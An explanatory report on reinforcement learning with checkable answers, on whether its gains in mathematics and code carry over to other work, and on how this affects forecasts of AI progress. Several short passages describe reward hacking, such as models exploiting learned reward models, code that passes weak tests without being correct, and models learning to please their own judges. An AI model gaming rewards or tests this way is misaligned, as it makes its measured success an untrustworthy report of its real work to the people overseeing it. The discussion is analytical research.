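# Whether reinforcement learning gains transfer beyond math and code, and what forecasts of AI progress assume about it

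## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and two ways beyond it

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of mostly human-written text. Developers then train it further. Since late 2024, much of this later training has been reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the scoring. Models have improved fast at both, and many forecasts of AI progress extend that pace into the coming years.

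It is less clear how far such forecasts hold for work that has no answer key, such as an essay or a research plan. Training on checkable problems may also improve that kind of work, an effect researchers call transfer. If it doesn't, developers need some other reward to train models on that work directly.

### From one question to one update

A training step starts with a question whose answer the developers already know. The model answers it several times, and because it draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, the answers differ. A verifier, meaning the program or model that decides whether an answer is right, compares each one with the reference. In the simplest scheme, answer $i$ earns the reward

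$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). Its version gave a reward of 10 for a right answer instead of 1. The training set had about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, and half were instructions that a short program can check, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words.

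A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy question every answer earns it. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore compares each answer with the others to the same question, a method it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) under the name group relative policy optimization. Each answer in a group of $G$ gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

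Suppose the model answers four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then changes the model's parameters to make the first answer more probable and the other three less probable. With three right answers and one wrong, each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. The method therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

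The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes a refinement, points out that every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whatever it contributed. A correct final answer therefore also reinforces any muddled reasoning that preceded it.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers to a pretrained model without first showing it any human-written solutions. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although the reward covered only the final answer and its format.

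It is debatable how much of this is new ability. DeepSeek-AI concluded that RL unlocked potential the pretrained model already had. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier found, in a much smaller run, that RL made the model's most common answer right more often but did not increase the share of questions for which at least one of many samples was right. This suggests that RL was promoting answers the model could already reach. But the model had 7 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the finding does not establish a general limit.

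### Verifiers and reward models

RL on language models is older than RLVR. In the earlier form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns from the comparisons to score any response. In an August 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check". It measures what raters tend to like, which is a stand-in for solving the problem, and a model in training soon finds responses that score well for no good reason. Karpathy gives the example of an assistant that answers many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to rate that highly. Developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, trained instead on the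 actual result of each game and could keep improving. Karpathy concluded that nobody had yet convincingly shown real RL on a language model in an open domain, at scale.

The remark is now out of date. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model", the next month, and Willison (2025) dates the RLVR boom from that release. DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. By December 2025 Karpathy himself was describing RLVR as the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a year-end review quoted by Willison. The labs had scaled up reinforcement learning by replacing the learned judge with a program wherever a program could check the answer.

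The "open domain" half of the remark is less dated. Karpathy asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. Software tests can check the rewritten code. For summaries and jokes, developers have since turned to substitutes such as rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a model judges one at a time. It is still unclear how well these substitutes work over long training.

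DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. It had no alternative to preference rewards for general helpfulness, but it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. It had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the work doesn't improve. In a direct comparison by the Allen Institute on grade-school math problems, training on the verifier alone worked better than training on the verifier plus a reward model's score.

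RLVR can weaken skills that the check doesn't cover, even when the check is exact. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, average scores across all benchmarks tended to fall as training pushed the model further from its starting point, although it was earning its rewards on the mathematics problems with correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, therefore understates the risk when it claims that RLVR has a single failure mode, in which an answer passes the check without being correct (code that exploits weak tests, for instance).

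### Why mathematics and programming came first

That 10,400-step run required more than five million graded answers, and no company could have hired people to grade them. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives this as the main reason for the early concentration on mathematics and code. She adds smaller reasons: step-by-step thinking suits these fields, the public finds them impressive, and code sells. With human graders, the number of attempts depends on how many graders a company can pay and how fast they work, and harder problems require scarcer specialists. When a proof checker or software tests do the grading, the limit is computing power, which the leading companies were buying in enormous quantities.

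Speed of grading matters even within programming. DeepSeek ran large-scale RL on programming-contest problems, which a test suite can grade quickly, but did little on software engineering tasks because they took too long to grade. It reported no large improvement over its previous model on software engineering benchmarks.

An automatic check is also useful after training. A finished model can attempt a problem many times and submit an attempt that passes. Without a check, it has to guess which attempt is best.

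Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much more pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to match the first reasoning models on mathematics and science benchmarks. Its central estimate was about ten times as much. The estimate is rough, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold, and it combines the effect of RL with the effect of letting the model write at greater length before answering. But the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train, so even a gain near the low end of that range would have required little extra compute.

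### Easy to verify and having a definite answer

Toner thinks that how easily an answer can be checked matters more for RLVR than whether the question has a single right answer. When reasoning models appeared, people often described them as good at questions with a clearly right or wrong answer. One of her examples is whether a certain reaction pathway will produce a certain substance, which has a definite answer that takes a laboratory experiment to find. Her other example is a poem that must meet fixed constraints. It has no single right answer, but anyone can quickly check whether a given poem meets the constraints, so it is the better candidate for RLVR. The Allen Institute's checkable instructions were tasks of this type.

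In the poem example, the program checks only the constraints, so a dull poem with the right number of lines earns full reward. For most writing, the part of the task that someone managed to write down as constraints is not the part readers care about.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei orders tasks by how long they take to check compared with how long they take to solve. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli benefits the general population would take years, though anyone can propose the diet in a second. An answer key makes a competition problem faster to check, and a thorough set of tests does the same for a program. Someone has to prepare the key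 or tests in advance, but only once per problem, and they can then be used to grade any number of attempts.

Wei's list of what makes a task trainable is stricter than "checkable":

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, beyond pass or fail.

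Karpathy, in a November 2025 post quoted by Willison, adds a practical condition: the model must be able to restart the task any number of times. The chemical synthesis is too slow and can't be repeated at the scale needed. A legal analysis would be unsuitable even if it were fast, because there is no agreement on whether the answer is correct.

Wei derives a "verifier's law" from his list: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But, as he notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. His evidence therefore comes nearly all from easy-to-verify tasks. It supports the claim that AI can master those tasks, but provides very little evidence about how much harder the rest are.

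### Recognising good work

Many people can tell a good logo from an amateur one without being able to design a good one themselves. Toner uses this example to explain the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and judging it. RLHF already relies on this gap in people, since a rater who couldn't write a decent poem about paperclips can pick the best of several. If models are also better at judging work than producing it, a model could act as the verifier for tasks that no program can check, including tasks it does badly itself.

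Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into something measurable. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a model $f$. A second model $g$, which may be the same one, scores those answers, and the scores are used to reweight them, for example by keeping only the top-scored ones. The gap is the improvement from reweighting:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

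Here $\hat{u}_g$ is the score that $g$ assigns, and $w$ turns scores into weights. If 40% of a model's answers are right, but 55% of those it rates highly are right, the gap is 15 percentage points, and training on the highly rated answers should help.

The team sampled 128 answers per question from several families of models and had the models grade them. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every grading method, so their own judgments didn't help them. With the better grading methods, the gap, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute. This is encouraging for using models as judges, but most models gained nothing on factual recall, where a model that doesn't know an answer can't recognise it either. The gap also shrank to zero within a few rounds when a model trained repeatedly on its own verdicts.

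*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar limit with logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three characters, but it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight without correct answers to learn from. Larger models made better use of their own feedback, and other studies have reported self-improvement in smaller models, so the model size needed seems to vary with the task and the model family.

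Both studies could measure the gap only because the researchers had the answer keys. Essays and research plans have no answer key, so no automatic test can detect that a model judges essays badly.

### Toner's two questions

In 2025 Toner said the outlook for the following years depended on two questions. Where beyond mathematics and code can developers automatically grade answers to hard problems? How far will gains in the graded areas carry over to everything else? She describes the first question as being about what developers can do at massive scale, and the second as being about what they don't need to do at that scale.

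On the first, she expected companies to try using language models as judges wherever they could. A model can evaluate almost anything, but its evaluation may not track what matters, and she thought companies would find out where this works only by trying it. Users of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) could also provide grades by marking each job as a success or a failure. At the time, she thought agents weren't yet useful enough for people to generate much of this data.

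On the second, she already saw some spillover. Noticing a mistake and backtracking, or breaking a problem into parts, are habits that a model can pick up from mathematics and use anywhere. Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts also suggests spillover, since only about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to consist of closed, easily verified tasks, where one would expect reasoning models to do especially well.

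Evidence from commercial products is hard to assign to either question, because a finished product looks the same whether its abilities came from a new way of grading or from transfer. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, was widely praised, and OpenAI said it had used RL on new browsing tasks to train it. Toner couldn't tell whether the company had found a way to grade web research automatically on a large scale, or whether a model already trained on mathematics and code had needed only a little extra training.

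Her central claim is that AI will keep advancing rapidly only if at least one of the two questions has an answer quite favorable to developers. If automatic grading spreads to new fields, developers can repeat there what they did in mathematics. If transfer is strong, they can keep scaling up training in the fields they have, and models will improve in the others with no extra work. If both grading and transfer fall short, models could still become extraordinary at mathematics and programming, but progress would stay narrow. She thought total failure on both was already ruled out.

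Toner's guess is in between. She expects automatic grading to reach some additional fields, though only a small proportion of what people want AI to do. She also expects the resulting transfer to be strong enough that small, hand-made training sets, possibly with hundreds or thousands of examples per field, will be enough for a much wider range of work. She leaves open how broad a field is. One set of examples might cover "be a personal assistant", or booking a flight and scheduling a meeting might each need a separate set. In the second case, developers would have to build or buy a very large number of RL environments, each with its own task, setting and scoring rule.

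## How a forecast of the RL runway depends on transfer

The runway of RL is the time, or the growth in computing power, over which developers can keep getting fast gains by doing more RL. Forecasting it requires estimating how quickly developers will increase the compute they use for RL, how much each increase raises a model's scores, and how much of the improvement carries over to work the model wasn't trained on. In May 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, published an estimate of the growth in compute. He saw signs that scores rise steadily with compute, but claimed this only for mathematics and programming. He had no figure for how much carries over to other work, one of the two questions Toner had raised, and called it highly uncertain.

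### Tenfold every few months

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and said o3 had used ten times as much training compute. Josh You takes this to mean RL compute alone, because in OpenAI's chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, the earliest version of o1 scored about 25% with roughly a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training compute would probably have been hopeless at AIME.

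How long such increases can continue depends on where they started, which OpenAI has not published. Josh You used DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in because its benchmark scores were close to o1's. His colleague Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's arithmetic steps) and cost about $1 million. The largest training runs of the time took more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Microsoft built a reasoning model with less than 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, but it first trained the model on reasoning generated by another company's model, so the figure is a poor guide to how much RL it takes to advance the frontier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

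On these figures, RL compute could grow by a factor of about 170 before it matched the largest training runs, which were also growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it catches up in about 11 months. Josh You considers a range of three to five months per tenfold increase, which gives about 8 to 15 months. He concluded that the two might meet within a year. After that, RL compute can't grow faster than training compute as a whole, so its growth slows to about fourfold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four.

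A later increase at xAI fits the fast phase. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) found that compute for post-training, the stage that includes RL, had been growing much faster than compute for pretraining, and that this probably couldn't last much more than another year. If so, the fast phase should be over or nearly over by late 2026.

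Josh You gave several reasons why the real path might differ. Developers could run short of difficult problems suitable for training. They may also need many parallel experiments to find out which problems and rewards work, and the compute for a final training run doesn't include those experiments. Counting FLOP also understates the chip time that RL needs. In a later analysis of research spending, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed during RL, against 15–35% during pretraining. An RL stage that uses as many FLOP as pretraining would therefore usually take more chip time. On the other hand, if most of the progress so far came from better data and algorithms, models could continue to improve quickly after compute growth slows.

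### From compute to scores

The estimate becomes a forecast of ability only with some rule that turns compute into scores. Josh You knew of no rigorous research on this for RL, but OpenAI's charts and the training curve of DeepSeek-R1 both looked roughly log-linear:

$$S(C) = a + b \log_{10} C$$

Here $C$ is RL compute, $S$ is the score and $b$ is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. Going from 1 to 10 units of compute raises the score as much as going from 10 to 100. Under this rule, scores would rise about five times more slowly after the fast phase ends. Tenfold growth every four months gives three tenfold increases a year, while fourfold growth a year gives only 0.6 of one.

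The value of $b$ is uncertain. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated it from OpenAI's charts. A hundredfold increase in RL compute took o1 from about 33% to about 66% on AIME, about 17 points per tenfold increase. Letting the model write more before answering helped about twice as much for the same proportional increase in compute. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL gave impressive gains only because it started from a very low base, and that further compute increases on that scale will soon be impractical.

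Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this rests on a handful of points from charts whose compute axis has no numbers. In separate, much smaller experiments, a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of group relative policy optimization, the method DeepSeek introduced. The reply also says that much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL in new domains rather than pushing mathematics and programming as far as possible. Even if the old curves were accurate, this makes them harder to extend, because they describe compute used largely on problems like those in the test, and developers now spread compute more widely.

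Josh You qualifies his claim about log-linear gains with "at least for math and coding tasks", so his estimate is a forecast of the runway in those two fields. Using it to predict progress in legal work or research planning requires an added assumption about transfer or about new ways of grading.

### Barnett's broader class of tasks

Josh You refers readers to Toner and to an earlier Epoch AI article by Matthew Barnett for more on generalization. Barnett is more hopeful, though mostly about grading. He expects reasoning models to excel at what he calls pure reasoning tasks, where the pretraining data contains a lot of relevant information and a program can check the result efficiently. He also allows another language model to be the checker if it can reliably judge quality.

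This allows Barnett to include work with no formal test. His example is Paul Grice's 1975 paper *Logic and Conversation*, which philosophers widely regard as well argued, though nobody can prove it correct. If good work is easy to recognise, developers could reward it directly. He therefore finds it plausible that reasoning models could greatly improve legal writing, theoretical research and financial modelling.

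The example is weaker than it looks, since a model may rate Grice's paper highly because the paper is famous. A judge used in training has to rank thousands of new arguments that nobody has assessed, many of them written by a model that is learning to get high scores from that judge.

Barnett thinks most economically valuable tasks fall outside his class. In video editing, for instance, the instructions for the software are online, but the skill of making each frame look right is mostly unwritten, and judging individual edits is expensive. He expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians at proving theorems while it still struggled to operate ordinary office software. He also doubted that reasoning models would automate AI research from end to end within a few years, because much of that research needs experiments. If he is right about the size of his class, even great success in grading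 legal and theoretical writing would leave most tasks to be improved by transfer or by slower, more expensive training.

### Three measures of transfer

People who disagree about transfer often mean different quantities by it. In this section, a task is "checked" if developers train on it with a verifier and "unchecked" if they don't. There are at least three ways to measure how much training on checked tasks helps with unchecked ones.

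The *spillover ratio* compares gains on different tasks after the same training:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{gain on unchecked tasks}}{\text{gain on checked tasks}}$$

The *sample penalty* of an unchecked task is the factor $k$ by which the training samples needed to reach a given score on it increase if a model trains on other tasks instead of on that one.

The *relative gain* also concerns a single task but holds the amount of training fixed:

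$$\tau = \frac{\text{gain on the task from training on other tasks}}{\text{gain on the task from training on it directly}}$$

The spillover ratio and the relative gain are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator. Suppose that training on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score by 20 points and its essay score by 2. The spillover ratio is 0.1. If the same amount of training on essays, with the best grader available, would have raised the essay score by only 4 points, the relative gain is 0.5. The low spillover ratio indicates that essays will improve slowly as developers scale up mathematics training. Switching to essay training would only double that rate, as the relative gain indicates, because essays are hard to train on by any known method.

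Another difficulty with the spillover ratio is that a point on one benchmark may not mean the same as a point on another. Researchers first have to put the gains on a common scale, for example as a share of the remaining room for improvement. If scores on the mathematics test are already near the maximum, the measured gain there will be small and the ratio will overstate transfer.

### The exchange between Leech and Pfau

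Gavin Leech's *AI in 2025* (2025), the editorial to an annual review of AI safety research, argues that AI became much more impressive over the year but not proportionally more useful. Models had improved at things developers explicitly trained for, such as coding and reading text in images, but had not hugely improved at everything else. Leech thought it was still unclear, after two years of trying, whether RL on tasks with a verifier helps with tasks that lack one.

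Jacob Pfau strongly disagreed. He suggested asking Claude Opus 4.5, then a new Anthropic model, to explain what a paper is about or to propose follow-up experiments. He thought a model with only pretraining surely couldn't do as well. Leech accepted this, since he hardly ever used a model without RL. A stricter comparison would be with a model trained by imitation on good examples of scientific explanation, using as much compute as the RL model received. Pfau conceded that such a model might match the RL model if someone prepared as many examples as RL generates. But he thought this comparison didn't matter much, because preparing that many examples would take far too much human labour.

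Leech then guessed that transfer was less than 10%, where 100% would mean that unchecked tasks improved fully in proportion to checked ones. He had hoped to borrow a standard coefficient from research on transfer learning, but he didn't find one in a quick search.

In reply, Pfau first separated the question of how well RL generalises at all from whether there is a special barrier between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks. He then estimated a different quantity, the number of samples needed when training on a nearby checked task relative to training directly. He supposed that this ratio is constant and most likely between 3 and 10. His example compared training on more olympiad problems with training on a looser question, such as which of two proofs is clearer. He added that the ratio isn't actually constant, because returns diminish within a narrow domain. He also agreed that some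 areas need training of their own, and that some of these are plausibly hard to verify.

The two guesses are compatible because Leech's covers unchecked tasks in general, while Pfau's covers those similar to the training tasks. Someone who has solved thousands of olympiad problems has read many proofs and could well have learned something about clarity from them, but writing a eulogy or making a hiring decision has less in common with solving olympiad problems.

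Neither man had data, and Leech explained why an outsider would struggle to get any. He didn't know which RL environments the companies used, so he couldn't tell which tasks belonged in the denominator of his ratio, and he didn't expect to find out. Another commenter suggested a test case: Claude had been getting better at Pokémon games, apparently without training on them. Leech was suspicious because he assumes that companies optimise for any benchmark people talk about a lot, but he said an explicit denial would change his mind. The commenter found a statement on the livestream of Claude's games that Claude had never trained on any Pokémon game, and Leech accepted it.

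The denial is evidence of transfer to a new task. But it is quite easy to tell whether a player has won a Pokémon battle. The example is therefore relevant to Pfau's question about RL in general, but it provides little evidence about whether gains transfer from tasks that are easy to verify to tasks that are hard to verify. Most claims about transfer also don't come with such a denial.

Leech also considered Grok 4 as a large-scale test of transfer. It scored very well on benchmarks, but he found it the most uneven of all models. Mechanize, which builds RL environments, had suggested that 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL might produce notable generalization. From a generous reading of xAI's marketing, Leech estimated that Grok 4 used about 2.5 × 10²⁶, and he suspected that the real figure was lower. Grok 4 is therefore weak evidence about whether transfer becomes strong at a greater scale.

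### What each measure does to the forecast

Suppose that checked tasks gain 20 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, slightly more than Ord's reading for AIME. Unchecked tasks would then gain 10 points if the spillover ratio is 0.5 and 2 points if it is 0.1.

Once compute growth slows to fourfold a year, checked tasks gain about 12 points a year. Unchecked tasks gain 6 points a year at a ratio of 0.5, and 1.2 at a ratio of 0.1. During the fast phase, when compute increased tenfold three times a year, unchecked tasks would have gained 6 points a year even at the lower ratio. Weak transfer could therefore have gone unnoticed during that phase and become obvious only after growth slowed.

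Now suppose instead that there is a constant fivefold sample penalty, that direct training on the unchecked task would also gain 20 points per tenfold increase, and that five times the samples cost five times the compute. Training on other tasks with compute $C$ then gives the score that direct training would give with $C/5$:

$$S(C/5) = a + 20\log_{10} C - 20\log_{10} 5 \approx a + 20\log_{10} C - 14$$

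The unchecked task is always 14 points behind where direct training would have put it, but it gains the same 20 points from each further tenfold increase. Developers make up the difference by using five times the compute. At fourfold growth a year, this takes about 14 months:

$$\frac{\log 5}{\log 4} \approx 1.16 \text{ years}$$

Pfau's range of 3 to 10 corresponds to a delay of about 10 to 20 months. At the earlier pace of tenfold every four months, a fivefold penalty would have caused a delay of less than three months.

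A low spillover ratio, by contrast, reduces the slope, so every future increase in compute yields a smaller gain on unchecked tasks than on checked ones. The gap between the two widens for as long as training continues, and no fixed amount of extra compute closes it. A tenfold sample penalty and a spillover ratio of 0.1 therefore lead to very different forecasts. To gain 20 points under the tenfold penalty, developers need one tenfold increase in compute beyond what direct training would take, which adds about 20 months if compute grows fourfold a year. With a ratio of 0.1, they need ten tenfold increases in all, which would take almost 17 years at the same rate.

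Pfau's caveat matters because a penalty that grows with training would also lower the slope. If the penalty doubles every time compute quadruples, for example, the useful part of the training grows only as the square root of compute. Unchecked tasks then gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 20, the same as with a spillover ratio of 0.5.

Transfer might also happen once and then stop. A commenter on Leech's review suggested that RL with checkable answers teaches models two general skills: writing notes that don't confuse them later, and working in a sensible order, such as reading the documentation before writing code and running the tests afterwards. Leech added backtracking. The commenter thought the largest gains were in skills that don't generalise at all, such as knowing where to put a function in a program. If this is right, tasks without checkable answers improve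 while the model is learning the general skills, but further training on mathematics and code adds little. A spillover ratio measured in the first year of reasoning models would be much too high for later years.

A single experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose that researchers increase training compute tenfold, and that direct training raises the score on some unchecked task by 20 points while training on other tasks raises it by 6. The relative gain is 0.3. A constant fivefold penalty, a permanently lower slope and a one-off gain from good habits could all produce this result, but they give different results as training grows:

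| Increase in training compute | Constant fivefold penalty | Permanently lower slope | One-off gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 times | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 times | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

To tell them apart, researchers would have to train on both the checked and the unchecked task at several scales, and know exactly what data the model had already been trained on.

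## What RL on math and code does to other skills

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model in one field and testing it in others. Two groups did this in 2025 with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, report that RL on mathematics alone improved a model in many other areas. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, report that gains from RL often disappear outside the field the model was trained in. The groups started from different kinds of model, tested different fields and averaged their scores differently, which explains much of the conflict.

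### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues first audited more than 20 models that various developers had tuned for reasoning. They used 12 benchmarks in three groups:

- mathematics: MATH500, OlympiadBench and two years of AIME;
- other reasoning: graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and healthcare exams (HeadQA);
- non-reasoning: questions about a passage (CoQA), following exact instructions (IFEval), spotting made-up content (HaluEval) and common sense about time (MC-TACO).

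They then averaged the gains within each group, each as a fraction of the starting score. If training takes the score on benchmark $b$ from $s_b$ to $t_b$, and group $g$ has $n_g$ benchmarks, the average gain is

$$D_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\left(\frac{t_b}{s_b} - 1\right)$$

The Transferability Index divides the gain in another group by the gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{D_g}{D_{\text{math}}}$$

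This index is a spillover ratio written as a percentage. An index of 50 means the other skills gained half as much as mathematics, relative to where they started, and a negative index means they got worse.

Some of the developers had used RL, and others had used supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. Huan and colleagues list results for nine models tuned by imitation. All nine had a negative index on the non-reasoning tests, though eight had a positive index on other reasoning. All six RL models on the list had a positive index on other reasoning, and all but DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8, had one on the non-reasoning tests.

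The audit makes RL look better than a fair comparison would. All six RL models started from a raw pretrained model, whereas seven of the nine imitation models started from one that already followed instructions well and so had more of that ability to lose.

### The same problems with two kinds of training

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues trained a single raw model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy had 140 steps of RL with a reward for correct answers only. Two other copies imitated solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after the team had discarded solutions with wrong answers. In one case the larger model had reasoned at length before answering, and in the other it had answered directly. The scores are percentages:

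| Benchmark | Before training | RL | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
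| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The RL model improved on every benchmark outside mathematics. The model trained to imitate long reasoning came close to it on mathematics and science questions, but got worse at programming and much worse on all four non-reasoning tests. Leech wanted a similar comparison between RL and imitation, but with good examples of the skill being tested, whereas these models imitated only mathematics.

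The RL model's index was 79.6 for other reasoning and 29.3 for non-reasoning, but each figure depends heavily on a single benchmark. ACPBench rose to about six times its starting score, while the other three reasoning tests gained between 7% and 37%. The first index would be about 15 without ACPBench, and the second would be about 5 without CoQA, which nearly tripled. Low starting scores inflate relative gains. The raw model scored 10.7% on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions, which is lower than guessing would normally give, so it was probably failing to answer in the required form. All three kinds of training raised ACPBench to between 65% and 69%, which also suggests that the models learned to answer in that form more than they learned to plan.

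The index has the opposite problem when the gain in mathematics is small. The model that imitated direct answers improved little at mathematics, but its index for other reasoning was 741.5, more than nine times the RL model's. The size of the index is therefore often uninformative, though its sign is still useful.

Without the two outliers, the RL model gained about 26 percentage points in mathematics, 9.5 on other reasoning tests and 4 on non-reasoning tests. Relative to the gain in mathematics, the spillover ratios are about 0.36 for other reasoning and 0.15 for non-reasoning. Both are higher than Leech's guess of less than 0.1 for tasks in general, but these tests are much more like exams than most work is.

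### Why imitation did more damage

In RL, a model learns from answers it wrote itself, so training mostly changes how often it writes things it already tended to write. Training a model to imitate another model pushes it towards that model's wording at every token, including tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right.

Huan and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how far each model's next-token probabilities had moved from the original model's. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On the instruction-following test, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the one that imitated direct answers. On MATH500, it was 0.084 and 0.372, respectively. The RL run had no penalty for drifting from the original model, so a penalty can't explain the difference. In one example, the models wrote a resignation email. The RL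 model's email had 14 tokens whose rank differed from the one the original model would have given them. An imitation model's email had 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of working through a math problem.

But the comparison wasn't perfectly matched. The imitation runs used a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL run, so each update could change the model more. Some of the drop in scores may also reflect the form of the model's answers more than its ability. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if content is factual, and guessing would score far above 2.3%. Imitation seems to have made the model less likely to give a plain answer, and it is unclear how much else it damaged.

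A later experiment found a similar pattern within mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false theorems. Before training, the model recognised 27% of true theorems as true. After imitating 1,000 counterexamples, it recognised none, because it had learned to offer a counterexample to everything. RL with a pass-or-fail reward then raised the figure to 65%, although every conjecture in the training set was false.

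When asked explicitly whether the theorem was true or false, the imitation model still recognised 21% of true theorems, down from 36% originally, so the training prompt triggered part of the collapse. Zouak and colleagues also tried a reward that gave partial credit. Success at finding counterexamples was the same 50%, but recognition of true theorems rose only to 34%. Two rewards can therefore produce the same success rate on the trained task and have very different effects on a skill outside it.

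### RL on models that could already reason

Hu and colleagues compared 18 open-weight models that developers had trained with RL to the models they started from, most of which could already hold a conversation or follow instructions. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables). On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on programming, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge benchmarks.

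Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the field they were trained on. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, which was trained on programming, had one of the largest losses outside its field, 23 points, yet it improved on six of the nine benchmarks there. Its score rose from 11% to 80% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but fell from 62% to 18% on LegalBench. Because the average counts every problem equally, one large benchmark can outweigh several small ones. Huan and colleagues weighted benchmarks equally and used relative gains. Their method would have made the same model look like a success for transfer.

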